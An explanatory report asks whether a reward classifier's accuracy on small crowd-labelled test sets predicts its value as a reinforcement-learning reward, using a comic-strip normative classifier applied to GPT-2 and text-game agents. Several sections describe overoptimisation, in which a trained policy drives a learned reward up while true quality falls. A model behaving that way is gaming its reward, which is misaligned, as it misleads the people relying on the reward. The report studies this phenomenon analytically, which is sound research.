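# Does a reward classifier's accuracy on a small crowd-labelled dataset predict its usefulness in reinforcement learning?

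## What does a reward classifier's accuracy figure measure?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a reward function assigns it a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs with high numbers more likely. In chess, the number comes from the rules of the game. Nobody has a formula for a good summary or a tactful reply, so engineers learn the reward from human judgements. A *reward classifier* is a model that is fitted to labelled examples and then used as the reward. It may classify outputs one at a time or compare two. *Reward model* is the general term for any learned reward. The model being trained is called the *policy*. Formally, a policy is a probability distribution over possible outputs or, for a robot, possible actions.

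Developers often report a single number for a reward classifier, its *held-out accuracy*, which is the share of labelled examples kept out of training on which the classifier agrees with the label. The number is attractive because measuring it takes little compute. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes a check on 50 to 200 examples for the small reward models in its companion code, which spares the user a full training run. Finding out what a reward does to a policy takes much more compute. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the reinforcement learning of one 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days, or 320 days on a single graphics processor. Hardware has improved since, but a test on held-out labels still takes far less compute than the experiment it stands in for.

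### From labels to a score

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI followed the usual procedure. They sampled short summaries of Reddit posts from several sources, including the current policy and the people who wrote the posts. Labellers, hired through a freelancing platform and two labelling firms, read a post with two summaries and picked the better one. The researchers then took a language model, added a layer that outputs a single number, trained the model to predict the labellers' choices, and measured its accuracy on held-out comparisons. They released 64,832 comparisons on the Reddit posts. Many reward classifiers are trained on a few hundred or a few thousand labels, but the steps are the same.

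Held-out accuracy therefore measures how often the classifier agrees with the labels. The designer wants *true quality*, as judged by careful human raters or some trusted stand-in, and a hired labeller's choice is only evidence of it. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely, but labellers and researchers agreed on only 77% of a set of comparisons.

The labels come in two forms. In the first, each output has its own label, either 1 (good or correct) or 0 (bad or incorrect). The classifier computes an unbounded score $w(x,y)$ for output $y$ to prompt $x$ and converts it into a probability with the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training raises $\sigma(w)$ on outputs labelled 1 and lowers it on outputs labelled 0. Models that predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct usually work this way.

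With comparisons, no output has a mark of its own, and the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a score $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

If one output scores 1 point higher than another, the predicted chance that it is preferred is 73%; if it scores 3 points higher, the chance is 95%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the labelled pairs. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and a single score is not the probability that an output is good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that converting a score into that probability takes a separate calibration step.

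Each form of label has its own accuracy. For $N$ single outputs with labels $\ell_i$ and a cut-off $\tau$, usually the score at which the probability is one half, accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[w(x_i,y_i) \ge \tau] = \ell_i\,\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. For pairs, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it as the share of pairs on which the sign of $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$ matches the sign of the true difference in quality. In practice the human choice stands in for the true difference.

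Accuracy on pairs and accuracy on single outputs are different quantities, and a figure of "80% accuracy" is hard to interpret without knowing which one it refers to. Random guessing scores 50% on pairs, while the score from always guessing the same label on single outputs depends on the share of good outputs in the set. A classifier can also rank every pair correctly but do badly on single outputs, because all its scores lie above the cut-off and it labels every output good.

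### What training does with the score

One step of reinforcement learning on a language model works roughly as follows. The policy samples some outputs for a prompt, and the reward classifier scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the average reward from each score to get the output's *advantage*, then changes the policy's parameters to make outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The next step uses fresh samples from the changed policy. The reward is normally the classifier's raw score, not its yes-or-no decision. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) describe how developers train the model to distinguish chosen from rejected text, then use its unnormalised output as a quantity to maximise.

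Most systems add a brake. The *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions, charges the policy for moving away from its starting point, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward becomes

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference to produce an output, that output loses $2.3\beta$ of reward. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that this penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still used the penalty as of 2026.

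A reward classifier can also be used in *best-of-n* sampling, which takes less compute than reinforcement learning. The policy produces $n$ outputs and the user keeps the one with the highest reward. Lambert points out that this leaves the policy unchanged. The selected outputs follow a new distribution, though, whose divergence from the old one is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. Researchers often use best-of-n as a quick substitute for a training run. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), for example, compares Bradley–Terry models with ordinary classifiers by using each to select the best of 500 outputs and measuring the improvement with a stronger "golden" reward. The classifiers generally did better.

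That contest is a measurement of *usefulness as a reward*, the other quantity in this report's title. For reinforcement learning, let $q(x,y)$ be true quality, $\pi_0$ the policy at the start and $\pi_T$ the policy after an amount of training $T$. Usefulness is the gain

$$U_T = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T}[q(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}[q(x,y)],$$

averaged over prompts. Razin and colleagues turn the same idea round and ask how long training takes to raise true quality by a fixed amount. Either way the result belongs to a classifier together with a particular policy, algorithm and training budget. Held-out accuracy has no $T$ in it and no $\pi$.

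$T$ matters because the gain may stop growing. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they trained a series of policies increasingly hard against an early version of their reward model. Labellers liked the summaries more at first, then less, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

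Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the curve in more detail by using a large reward model, the *gold reward model*, in place of human judgment. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. The gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ under best-of-n and $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ under reinforcement learning, where $d$ is the square root of the divergence from the starting policy and $\beta$ is a fitted constant unrelated to the KL penalty. Both expressions rise to a peak and then fall as $d$ grows. In the same experiments, the KL penalty did not improve the trade-off between gold score and $d$. Its effect was similar to stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

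Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, which a held-out test reveals. In overoptimisation, the policy does improve at what the reward measures, but the reward was never quite the right target. A held-out test cannot detect this as it happens, because the classifier is frozen during training and its accuracy on a fixed test set is the same at the start, at the peak and during the decline. At most, that accuracy could help predict how high the peak will be or how soon it will come.

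### Five outputs, two classifiers

An invented example shows how the two quantities can diverge. A policy has to summarise a forum post and has only five possible outputs. Classifiers A and B each give a reward of 1 to outputs they classify as good summaries and 0 to the rest. The last two columns show the push on each output at the first step, calculated as its probability times its advantage.

| Output | Policy's probability | True label | Reward from A | Reward from B | Push under A | Push under B |
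|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fluent, but omits the post's question | 0.40 | 0 | **1** | 0 | +0.08 | −0.16 |
| 2. Full and correct | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.06 | +0.18 |
| 3. Gets a fact wrong | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| 4. Terse but complete | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| 5. One word, forty times over | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |

On a test set that contains each output once, classifiers A and B both label four out of five outputs correctly, an accuracy of 80%. A mislabels the output that the policy produces most often, so the largest upward push goes to a bad summary. B's only mistake is on an output that the policy never produces, so its pushes are exactly those that the true labels would give.

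Suppose the policy has one adjustable parameter per output and is trained without a KL penalty. True quality starts at 0.40 and initially rises more than five times as fast under B as under A, although the two classifiers have the same accuracy. With further training, true quality approaches 1 under B. Under A, it rises only to about 0.42, because the policy produces output 3 less often, and then overoptimisation drives it towards zero as output 1 replaces the two good summaries.

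The multiplication by probability applies beyond this example. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) derive it for a simple class of policies, with a single prompt and exact updates. They object to standard ranking accuracy because it weights all wrong rankings equally. They also prove that wrong rewards on sufficiently improbable outputs barely change the course of training.

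The proof requires the outputs to be improbable, with a probability threshold that shrinks exponentially as training goes on. B's error on output 5 is harmless only while the policy doesn't produce the repeated word. If that output's starting probability had been small instead of zero, a long enough run or a large enough best-of-n might have produced it, and B would have given it full reward.

Weighting the test by what the policy produces would help. A would then be right 60% of the time and B always. Razin and colleagues make the same point about public benchmarks, because a reward model scores only the current policy's outputs during training, and accuracy on very different text may be misleading. But weighted accuracy would still only count correct decisions, while training depends on the size of every score. Accuracy doesn't measure how widely the rewards vary across the policy's likely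 outputs. For example, a third classifier might give good summaries 0.51 and bad ones 0.49. With a cut-off of 0.5 it would be perfectly accurate, but it would push the policy one-fiftieth as hard as the true labels do, unless someone rescaled its scores.

A classifier can also be more useful for training than its accuracy suggests. Adding the same large constant to every score puts every output above the cut-off, which may sharply reduce accuracy on single outputs. But the algorithm subtracts the average score to compute the advantages, so the constant cancels out and training is unaffected.

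Lambert and Calandra call the general problem *objective mismatch*. Developers fit the reward model to agree with held-out labels, where agreement often reaches at most 60–75%, and then assume that its score will reflect the quality of the resulting policy. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" in *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook.

None of this proves that accuracy is a poor guide in practice. An example with five outputs can be constructed to show almost anything, and real classifiers may make their mistakes in places where a better test score does mean a better reward. Some connection must exist, because a policy can't learn anything useful from a classifier that is at chance on every kind of output. The open question is how often the classifier with the higher held-out accuracy also produces the larger gain in true quality, when a developer is choosing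 among realistic candidates and the task, starting policy, algorithm and amount of training are held fixed.

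## What happened when a classifier trained on 1,387 sentences became a reward?

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and the University of Kentucky built a small classifier of good and bad behaviour, measured its accuracy, and used it to train a text generator and several game-playing agents. The models are small by current standards, but the papers report both the classifier's accuracy and the results of training with it, so the two can be compared.

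### Labels from a comic strip

*Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) took its labels from *Goofus and Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Each strip shows two boys in similar everyday situations, where Gallant behaves well and Goofus badly. The researchers extracted the text of strips published between 1995 and 2017 and labelled each sentence by character. Gallant's actions counted as "normative", meaning that they conform to what society expects, and Goofus's as "non-normative". The researchers replaced the boys' names with pronouns so that a model could not infer the label from the name. They used half of the resulting 1,387 sentences, about 690, for training and the other half for testing.

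Frazier and colleagues compared several models on the test half. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, matched the labels 61.4% of the time before any training on the strip. Two older kinds of neural network, trained on the strip, reached 68.7% and 75.4%. After training, XLNet, another language model, reached 84.6% and BERT reached 90.8%. With a test set of this size, chance alone could move BERT's 90.8% by about two points either way.

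Twenty human raters matched the strip's labels on 81.8% of sentences. The classifier's higher accuracy doesn't mean that it judged behaviour better, because it had trained on hundreds of sentences from the same strip and the raters answered a slightly different question. They were told to judge whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, and a boy who cheerfully gives up his turn may be surprising without being badly behaved. The raters' mistakes fit this explanation. Of the sentences they called normative, 92.5% were Gallant's, but they called only 76.8% of Gallant's sentences normative.

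The 90.8% score measures how well the classifier can tell which of two fictional boys a sentence describes. That depends largely on good behaviour, which the strip exists to teach, but also partly on how the magazine's writers phrase things. A test drawn from the same strip can't separate the two.

### Accuracy on other stories

Frazier and colleagues tried to separate them by also testing the classifier on *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of story plots for writers, and on plot summaries that fans of *Star Trek*, *Doctor Who* and similar series had written for online encyclopedias. Neither source has a Goofus or a Gallant, so here the labels did come from a crowd. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged each event.

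The researchers removed *Plotto*'s racist and misogynistic plots, which left 900, and then discarded every plot on which more than one worker dissented, which left 555. They were stricter with the science fiction, where a single dissenting vote removed an event, and this cut 800 events to 445. Both filters remove cases that people find hard, which probably raises the accuracy of any classifier tested on what remains.

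The results give "zero-shot" accuracy for models trained only on the comic strip and "fine-tuned" accuracy for the same models after further training on labelled examples of the new text.

| Test text | BERT, zero-shot | XLNet, zero-shot | BERT, fine-tuned | XLNet, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | 74.1% | 54.3% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Science fiction | 65.0% | 73.1% | 87.4% | 83.9% |

Some of what BERT learned from the strip carried over to other texts. Its accuracy rose from 52.9% to 74.1% on *Plotto* and from 43.0% to 65.0% on science fiction, although it was trained on no labels from either. But the precision and recall that Frazier and colleagues report imply that only about a quarter of the *Plotto* events belonged to the smaller class, so a program that always guessed the larger class would have had about the same accuracy there.

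The ranking of the two models also reversed. BERT was six points ahead of XLNet on the comic strip but eight points behind it on science fiction. Before any reinforcement learning had begun, a developer who chose a reward for science fiction stories by held-out accuracy on the strip would already have picked BERT, the model that did worse on science fiction.

*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) gives the earlier paper's zero-shot transfer results as 83% and 85%. The best zero-shot results in that paper are 74.1% and 73.1%, both in the 2019 version and in the version presented at a conference under the same title (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2020). The cited figures are much closer to the fine-tuned results, so the two sets of results were most likely mixed up, although 85% doesn't exactly match any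 transfer result. The 2021 paper used the classifier zero-shot, so a reader who takes 83% and 85% as its accuracy on unfamiliar text will expect a much better reward than the agents received.

### Training GPT-2 to write fewer bad sentences

The classifier was first used as a reward in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, where Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) tried to make GPT-2 describe theft, cruelty and the like less often. GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 after training it on text from the internet. The researchers ran the experiment on five datasets, using the comic-strip classifier and similar classifiers, including one for toxic language and one for sentiment.

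The method is a policy gradient, the family of algorithms that the five-output example above also uses. The classifier's verdict on each sentence enters the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small. In its simplest form the loss for a sampled sentence $y$ is

$$L(y) = -R(y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $R$ is positive for a sentence that the classifier approves and negative for one that it rejects. If $R$ is negative, the loss shrinks as the sentence becomes less likely, and the term works as a penalty. The penalty lowers the probability of a rejected sentence without specifying what should replace it. Probabilities must add up to one, so the lost probability spreads over everything else GPT-2 might write, including bad sentences that the classifier fails to catch.

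Peng and colleagues checked the normative classifier against human judgments of generated text and found it 81–90% accurate. This is a better estimate of on-policy accuracy than the 90.8% on the comic strip, because the classifier has to judge generated text during training. They report that training cut non-normative text by 27–61%, depending on the dataset.

The size of the improvement also depended on who did the counting. In the science fiction run, bad outputs fell by 55% according to the classifier and by 31% according to human raters. It is tempting to put the gap down to the classifier's ordinary error rate, but ordinary errors would have the opposite effect. Suppose a share $p$ of GPT-2's sentences is truly bad, and a judge catches a share $s$ of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the good ones. The judge then counts $f + p(s-f)$ as bad. If training lowers $p$ from $p_0$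 to $p_1$ while the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge sees a relative fall of

$$\frac{p_0 - p_1}{p_0 + f/(s-f)},$$

which is smaller than the true fall, $(p_0-p_1)/p_0$, whenever $f$ is above zero. A classifier with steady errors would therefore understate the improvement.

A gap in the other direction could arise if the classifier's errors change during training. The penalty removes the bad sentences that the classifier recognises and leaves the others, so it misses a growing share of the bad sentences that remain. Alternatively, human raters may understate the fall, because they make mistakes too. If raters miss 20% of bad sentences and wrongly flag 20% of good ones, they would measure a true fall from 40% to 18% (a 55% reduction) as a fall from 44% to 31% (about 30%). Either explanation fits these two numbers, and both may be partly right. In either case, the classifier's own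 count is weak evidence of success, because the training was designed to reduce that count.

Across the five main runs, the more accurate classifiers tended to produce larger gains, as judged by human raters. This is some evidence that accuracy predicts usefulness, and the only such evidence in this classifier's history. However, with only five runs, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the conventional 5% level. The runs also differed in much more than accuracy. Each used its own kind of text, so GPT-2 started with a different share of bad sentences to remove, and toxic language may be easier to recognise and avoid than a breach of manners. An easy domain would then raise both the accuracy and the gain, even if accuracy had no effect on the gain.

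The runs on balanced data make the second explanation seem more plausible. Peng and colleagues reused the toxicity and sentiment classifiers with equal parts good and bad text, and bad outputs fell by only 13% and 17%. The gain changed with the data, even though the classifiers' accuracy on a fixed test set stayed the same. A fair test of accuracy would train GPT-2 on one dataset, using several classifiers of different accuracy as rewards.

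### Three ways to use the score in a game

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) applied the classifier, which had been trained on sentences, to actions. They built three small worlds in TextWorld, a framework for games in which the player reads descriptions and types commands. In each world, the game's own reward conflicts with good behaviour in a different way.

- In Playground World, a child collects sports gear, attends a team meeting and goes out to play. Helping or annoying teammates earns nothing.
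- In Superhero World, the hero has to get information about a bank robbery and then stop it. Beating the informant and shooting the robbers is the shorter route. The longer one involves doing the informant a favour and talking the robbers into surrender.
- In Clerk World, a post office worker earns a reward for each form stamped. Every time the worker stops to help a customer or colleague, one form at random loses its reward.

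The agents chose from a list of permitted commands, such as "go west", which were too short for a classifier trained on full sentences. So Al Nahian and colleagues asked 50 crowd workers to describe the actions in a phrase, and kept three descriptions of each action. At every step the program picked one of the three at random and gave it to the classifier. The classifier had not been trained on any of the games.

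The classifier gives each description two unbounded scores, $L_{\text{norm}}$ for normative and $L_{\neg\text{norm}}$ for non-normative. The researchers tried three ways of using these scores with advantage actor-critic, a standard algorithm in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how much reward will follow.

*GG-pos* multiplies the game's reward by the normative score, so that $R = R_{\text{env}} \times L_{\text{norm}}$.

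*GG-mix* multiplies the environment reward by the difference between the scores, so that $R = R_{\text{env}} \times (L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\neg\text{norm}})$. If the non-normative score is larger, a positive reward becomes a penalty.

*GG-shaped* changes how the agent chooses actions and leaves the reward unchanged, which researchers call policy shaping. The actor network gives each permitted action $a_i$ a score $L_{a_i}$, the program multiplies that score by $L_{\text{norm}} - L_{\neg\text{norm}}$, and the agent samples from the adjusted scores. The classifier's output influences the agent's choices throughout training, but it isn't strictly a reward.

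Al Nahian and colleagues trained each agent five times in each world and compared it with a baseline that received only the game's reward.

| World | Baseline | GG-pos | GG-mix | GG-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Full game score; learns that normative actions are unnecessary | Full game score; about 40% normative actions | Full game score | Full game score; about 40% normative actions |
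| Superhero | Prefers the violent shortcut | Almost always takes the peaceful route | Almost always takes the peaceful route | Usually takes the peaceful route, but not consistently |
| Clerk | Highest game score; doesn't help others | Almost never helps | Almost never helps | Helps far more often; about 40% of the best game score |

In Superhero World, a classifier trained on a children's comic turned agents away from violence in a setting the comic never covers. The classifier's zero-shot accuracy on science fiction was 65% or 73%, depending on the model, which is too low to suggest such a clean result.

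GG-pos and GG-mix did badly in Clerk World, but the classifier's accuracy had little to do with it. Al Nahian and colleagues' formulas multiply the classifier's score by the game reward, which is zero for helping a customer, so even a perfect classifier would have given the agent no more reason to help. This is a simpler explanation than the one they suggest, which is that the normative reward didn't make up for the game reward lost by helping.

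Helping a teammate in Playground World also earns no game reward, so by the same arithmetic GG-pos gave the agent no reward for it. Yet about 40% of that agent's counted actions were normative. This may be because of how the paper counts actions.

### What counted as a normative action

Al Nahian and colleagues measured behaviour as the number of normative actions divided by the total number of normative and task-oriented actions. Task-oriented actions are those on the shortest path to finishing the game. They defined normative actions as all other permitted actions except those that make the player fail.

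An agent in Playground World would get credit under this definition for annoying its teammates, because that is neither on the shortest path nor a cause of failure. Waiting, looking around and eating would also count. The researchers write that they labelled only a subset of the actions, so their list may have been more sensible than the definition. But the measure as written can't distinguish a considerate agent from one that wanders, and an agent can wander in Playground World without losing reward. This is less of a problem in Superhero World, where the researchers compared normative with non-normative actions directly.

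No human raters judged the agents' behaviour, so the evidence that the agents improved rests on the researchers' labels. The case for a real gain in quality is strongest in Superhero World, where the labels match a difference most people would recognise.

### Which actions the classifier approved of

The paper also lists the classifier's average normative and non-normative scores for 36 actions, after normalisation. "Annoy teammates" scores 0.345 for normative and 0.218 for non-normative, and "make fun of others" scores 0.324 and 0.202. The pairs don't add up to 1, so they aren't ordinary class probabilities. Only five actions score higher for non-normative than for normative: "beat informant", "go north", "go south", "go east" and "go west".

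A classifier that rates nearly every action as acceptable can still work as a reward if it ranks the actions correctly. In six pairs of actions from the list, one is obviously better than the other. The figures below are the normative score minus the non-normative score.

| Better action | Margin | Worse action | Margin | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.163 | Annoy teammates | 0.127 | Yes |
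| Share ideas | 0.107 | Interrupt team | 0.073 | Yes |
| Pay attention | 0.123 | Ignore meeting | 0.130 | No |
| Join meeting | 0.090 | Avoid meeting | 0.148 | No |
| Ask informant | 0.039 | Beat informant | −0.024 | Yes |
| Prompt surrender | 0.015 | Shoot robbers | 0.035 | No |

Three out of six is no better than chance, but six pairs are far too few to estimate an accuracy, and an average over three descriptions can hide large differences between them. Even so, the mistakes are surprising in Playground World, which Al Nahian and colleagues designed to resemble the comic as closely as possible. They are also hard to reconcile with the success in Superhero World, where the agents chose the peaceful route even though the classifier scored shooting the robbers slightly higher than asking them to surrender. However, that route includes other actions, such as calling the police, which has a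 high margin of 0.109, and the agents received unnormalised scores that the averages may not reflect well.

The low scores for walking may have done more damage. "Go south" has a margin of −0.086, which makes it the least normative action on the list, well below beating an informant. In Clerk World the agent has to walk between rooms to find forms, and GG-shaped multiplies the score of every permitted action by the classifier's margin. Al Nahian and colleagues attribute the lost game score to the agent helping customers, but some of the loss may have occurred because the classifier discouraged the agent from moving. They also note that the fall in game reward late in Clerk World training did not come from an increase in normative actions.

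GG-shaped also reverses the classifier's effect on every action with a negative score, a problem that no classifier could fix. The formula multiplies the actor's scores, which are unnormalised and can be negative, by the classifier's margin. If an action has a score of −2 and the classifier rates it favourably with a margin of 1.5, the product is −3 and the action becomes less likely. An unfavourable margin of the same size gives +3 and makes the action more likely. The actor network may learn to work around this, since it trains with the adjustment in place.

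### The effect of rephrasing

The classifier's input was a crowd worker's sentence about an agent's action, not the action itself. In one example from the paper, a worker expanded the command "eat carrot" to "He ate the carrot but it was gross." The carrot is incidental to the game, but the classifier has to label the whole sentence, including the disgust. Al Nahian and colleagues observe that workers added few charged words to actions where one might expect them, such as shooting robbers, and some to vague actions such as going, waiting and looking. That may be why the compass directions score so badly.

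The researchers trained separate GG-mix agents on each of the three sets of descriptions. In Superhero World, two of the sets produced agents that strongly preferred the normative route. The classifier misclassified some descriptions in the third set, and the agent trained on that set mixed normative and non-normative actions. All three agents had the same classifier, game and algorithm, so whether the reward worked depended on the wording of a few sentences.

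This result is better evidence about whether accuracy predicts usefulness than the comparison between runs in Peng and colleagues' paper, because only one thing changed. Accuracy on the comic strip was 90.8% in all three cases, so it couldn't have distinguished the agents. Accuracy on the descriptions themselves would have done so, at least roughly, since the set with the misclassified descriptions was the one that failed. Measuring it would have meant labelling only 108 sentences, three for each of 36 actions, which a person could do in an afternoon.

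The classifier's usefulness also depended on the algorithm. Al Nahian and colleagues tried to train the game agents with an adaptation of the loss penalty that had worked on GPT-2, but these agents generally struggled to converge, so the classifier was close to useless with that combination of policy and algorithm.

### Later uses of the comic strip

The group kept working with the comic but focused less on the yes-or-no label. In *Learning Social Norms from Stories*, a doctoral thesis proposal, Frazier (2022) lists the GPT-2 and game experiments as finished work and then describes their limits: acceptable behaviour isn't binary, and a single event often can't be judged apart from what came before it. In slides for the talk *Practical Value Alignment Using GPT-4o (and T5)*, Harrison (2024) names "black and white morality" as an issue and moves on to extracting the principle behind each scene,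 such as curiosity or politeness.

*The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. It presents the original 1,387 texts and 819 of the images as a dataset for other researchers, and labels those 819 scenes with principles from a list of 27. Crowd workers agreed only moderately on which principle applied, so the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, choose two for each scene. People then checked a sample and accepted at least one of the two principles in 93% of cases and both in 61%.

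The paper also contains new accuracy figures for the old task. A BERT classifier trained on 832 of the texts matched the character labels on 94.05% of the other 555. A similar model, trained and tested only on texts with images, reached 72.9%. It had 655 training examples, a fifth fewer, which seems too small a difference to explain a 21-point drop. The texts with images may be harder to classify, or the lower score may be due to chance, since the test set was smaller. An off-the-shelf sentiment model scored 62.5% on the larger test set, so telling Gallant from Goofus takes more than detecting a pleasant tone.

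Some of the remaining errors come from the labels. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues give the example of a boy who tells his father he thinks he broke the camera, and apologises. Breaking the camera was bad and admitting it was good, but labelling by character gives the whole sentence a single label, good or bad. A classifier could gain accuracy by learning how the strip's writers tend to treat such cases, without getting better at judging behaviour.

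Policy shaping has continued with other models of morality. *Patronus*, a project from Delft University of Technology, scores actions on five dimensions, including care, fairness and loyalty, and uses the scores to steer agents on Jiminy Cricket, a benchmark of text games for testing moral behaviour. It reports substantially less immoral behaviour than standard baselines, with no loss of task performance. The 2025 corpus paper describes its data as suitable for value alignment but trains no policy, so it leaves open whether the classifier with 94% accuracy would make a better reward than the one with 90.8%.

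## How reliable is an accuracy figure from a small crowd-labelled test set?

The comic-strip classifier scored 90.8% accuracy on one half of a 1,387-sentence dataset. A different half or a different set of labels would have given a slightly different figure. The figure is therefore uncertain even before anyone uses the classifier as a reward.

### The margin of error

A classifier's true accuracy is the share it would get right in an unlimited supply of similar examples. A test on $N$ independent examples gives an estimate $\hat p$, with a standard error of

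$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}.$$

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of $\hat p$. If researchers repeated the test many times with fresh examples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy. For an accuracy of 90.8% on 694 sentences, the margin is about 2 points. For an accuracy of 81% on 100 sentences, it is nearly 8 points, so the true accuracy could easily be 75% or 87%.

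| Test examples | Margin if the score is 80% | Margin if the score is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.1 points | ±8.3 points |
| 100 | ±7.8 | ±5.9 |
| 200 | ±5.5 | ±4.2 |
| 700 | ±3.0 | ±2.2 |
| 2,000 | ±1.8 | ±1.3 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. The check on 50 to 200 examples in Lambert's textbook can expose a badly broken reward model, but it can't reliably distinguish 80% accuracy from 85%.

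The formula works worst on small test sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that, in simulated tests with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives a margin of zero to a classifier that gets 20 out of 20 right. Both that paper and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommend the Wilson interval as one alternative. It behaves roughly as if the test had four extra examples, two right and two wrong. For a score of 20 out of 20, it gives a range of 84% to 100%, and for 81 out of 100, it gives 72% to 87%.

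Many researchers don't report a margin of error. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, searched for psychology articles that used language models and reported scores of this kind. Fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

Both intervals assume independent examples, but the examples in small datasets often aren't independent. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) starts with 337 pairs of tutors' replies that people had compared, and extends them to 414 by inferring that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The 77 extra pairs contain no new human judgement, so a margin of error based on 414 would be too small. They are probably also easier than average, because A and C are two steps apart in quality.

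### Comparing two classifiers

Choosing between two classifiers takes more data than roughly estimating the accuracy of one. If the classifiers have separate test sets, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$. Suppose A scores 81% and B scores 85%, each on its own 500 examples. The 4-point difference is smaller than its margin of error of 4.6 points, so A may still be the better classifier.

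Testing both on the same examples helps, because both then face the same hard items and, as Bowyer and colleagues explain, the variation they share cancels out. Only the items that exactly one classifier gets right affect the comparison. If A alone is right on $b$ items and B alone on $c$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(c-b)^2}{N}}.$$

Suppose A and B are tested on the same 500 items, and A alone is right on 20 of them and B alone on 40. Their scores are still 81% and 85%, but the margin of error on the difference falls to 3.0 points, so B's lead is now unlikely to be due to chance. McNemar's test uses the same two counts.

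By this standard, the reversal between BERT and XLNet in the previous section is less certain than it looks. BERT's lead on the comic strip was 6.2 points, well outside the margin of 3.4 for separate tests. XLNet's lead on science fiction was 8.1 points, but the precision and recall in *Learning Norms from Stories* imply a test set of only 223 events, half of the 445, and a margin of 8.5 points for separate tests. Both models were tested on the same events, so the paired formula applies. By that formula, the lead is significant if exactly one model was right on fewer than about 85 events, but the published totals allow anything from 52 to 138. The reversal may be real, but the published totals are not enough to confirm it.

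### Random mistakes in the labels

More test examples don't help if the labels are wrong. With two classes, a classifier agrees with a label when both are right or when both are wrong. If the true accuracy is $a$ and a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at random, the measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

A classifier that is right 95% of the time scores 86% on a test set where 10% of the labels are wrong. It loses 9.5 points on items where it is right and the label is wrong, and gains half a point on items where both are wrong and so agree.

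If a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier scores only $1-e$. In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove that no classifier can do better in the long run, provided that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class and the correct label remains the most common one. A developer who knows $e$ can convert the measured accuracy $m$ into the true accuracy, $a = (m-e)/(1-2e)$. If $e$ is unknown, a score of 86% could mean a true accuracy of 86% with perfect labels, 90% with 5% of the labels wrong, or 100% with 14% wrong.

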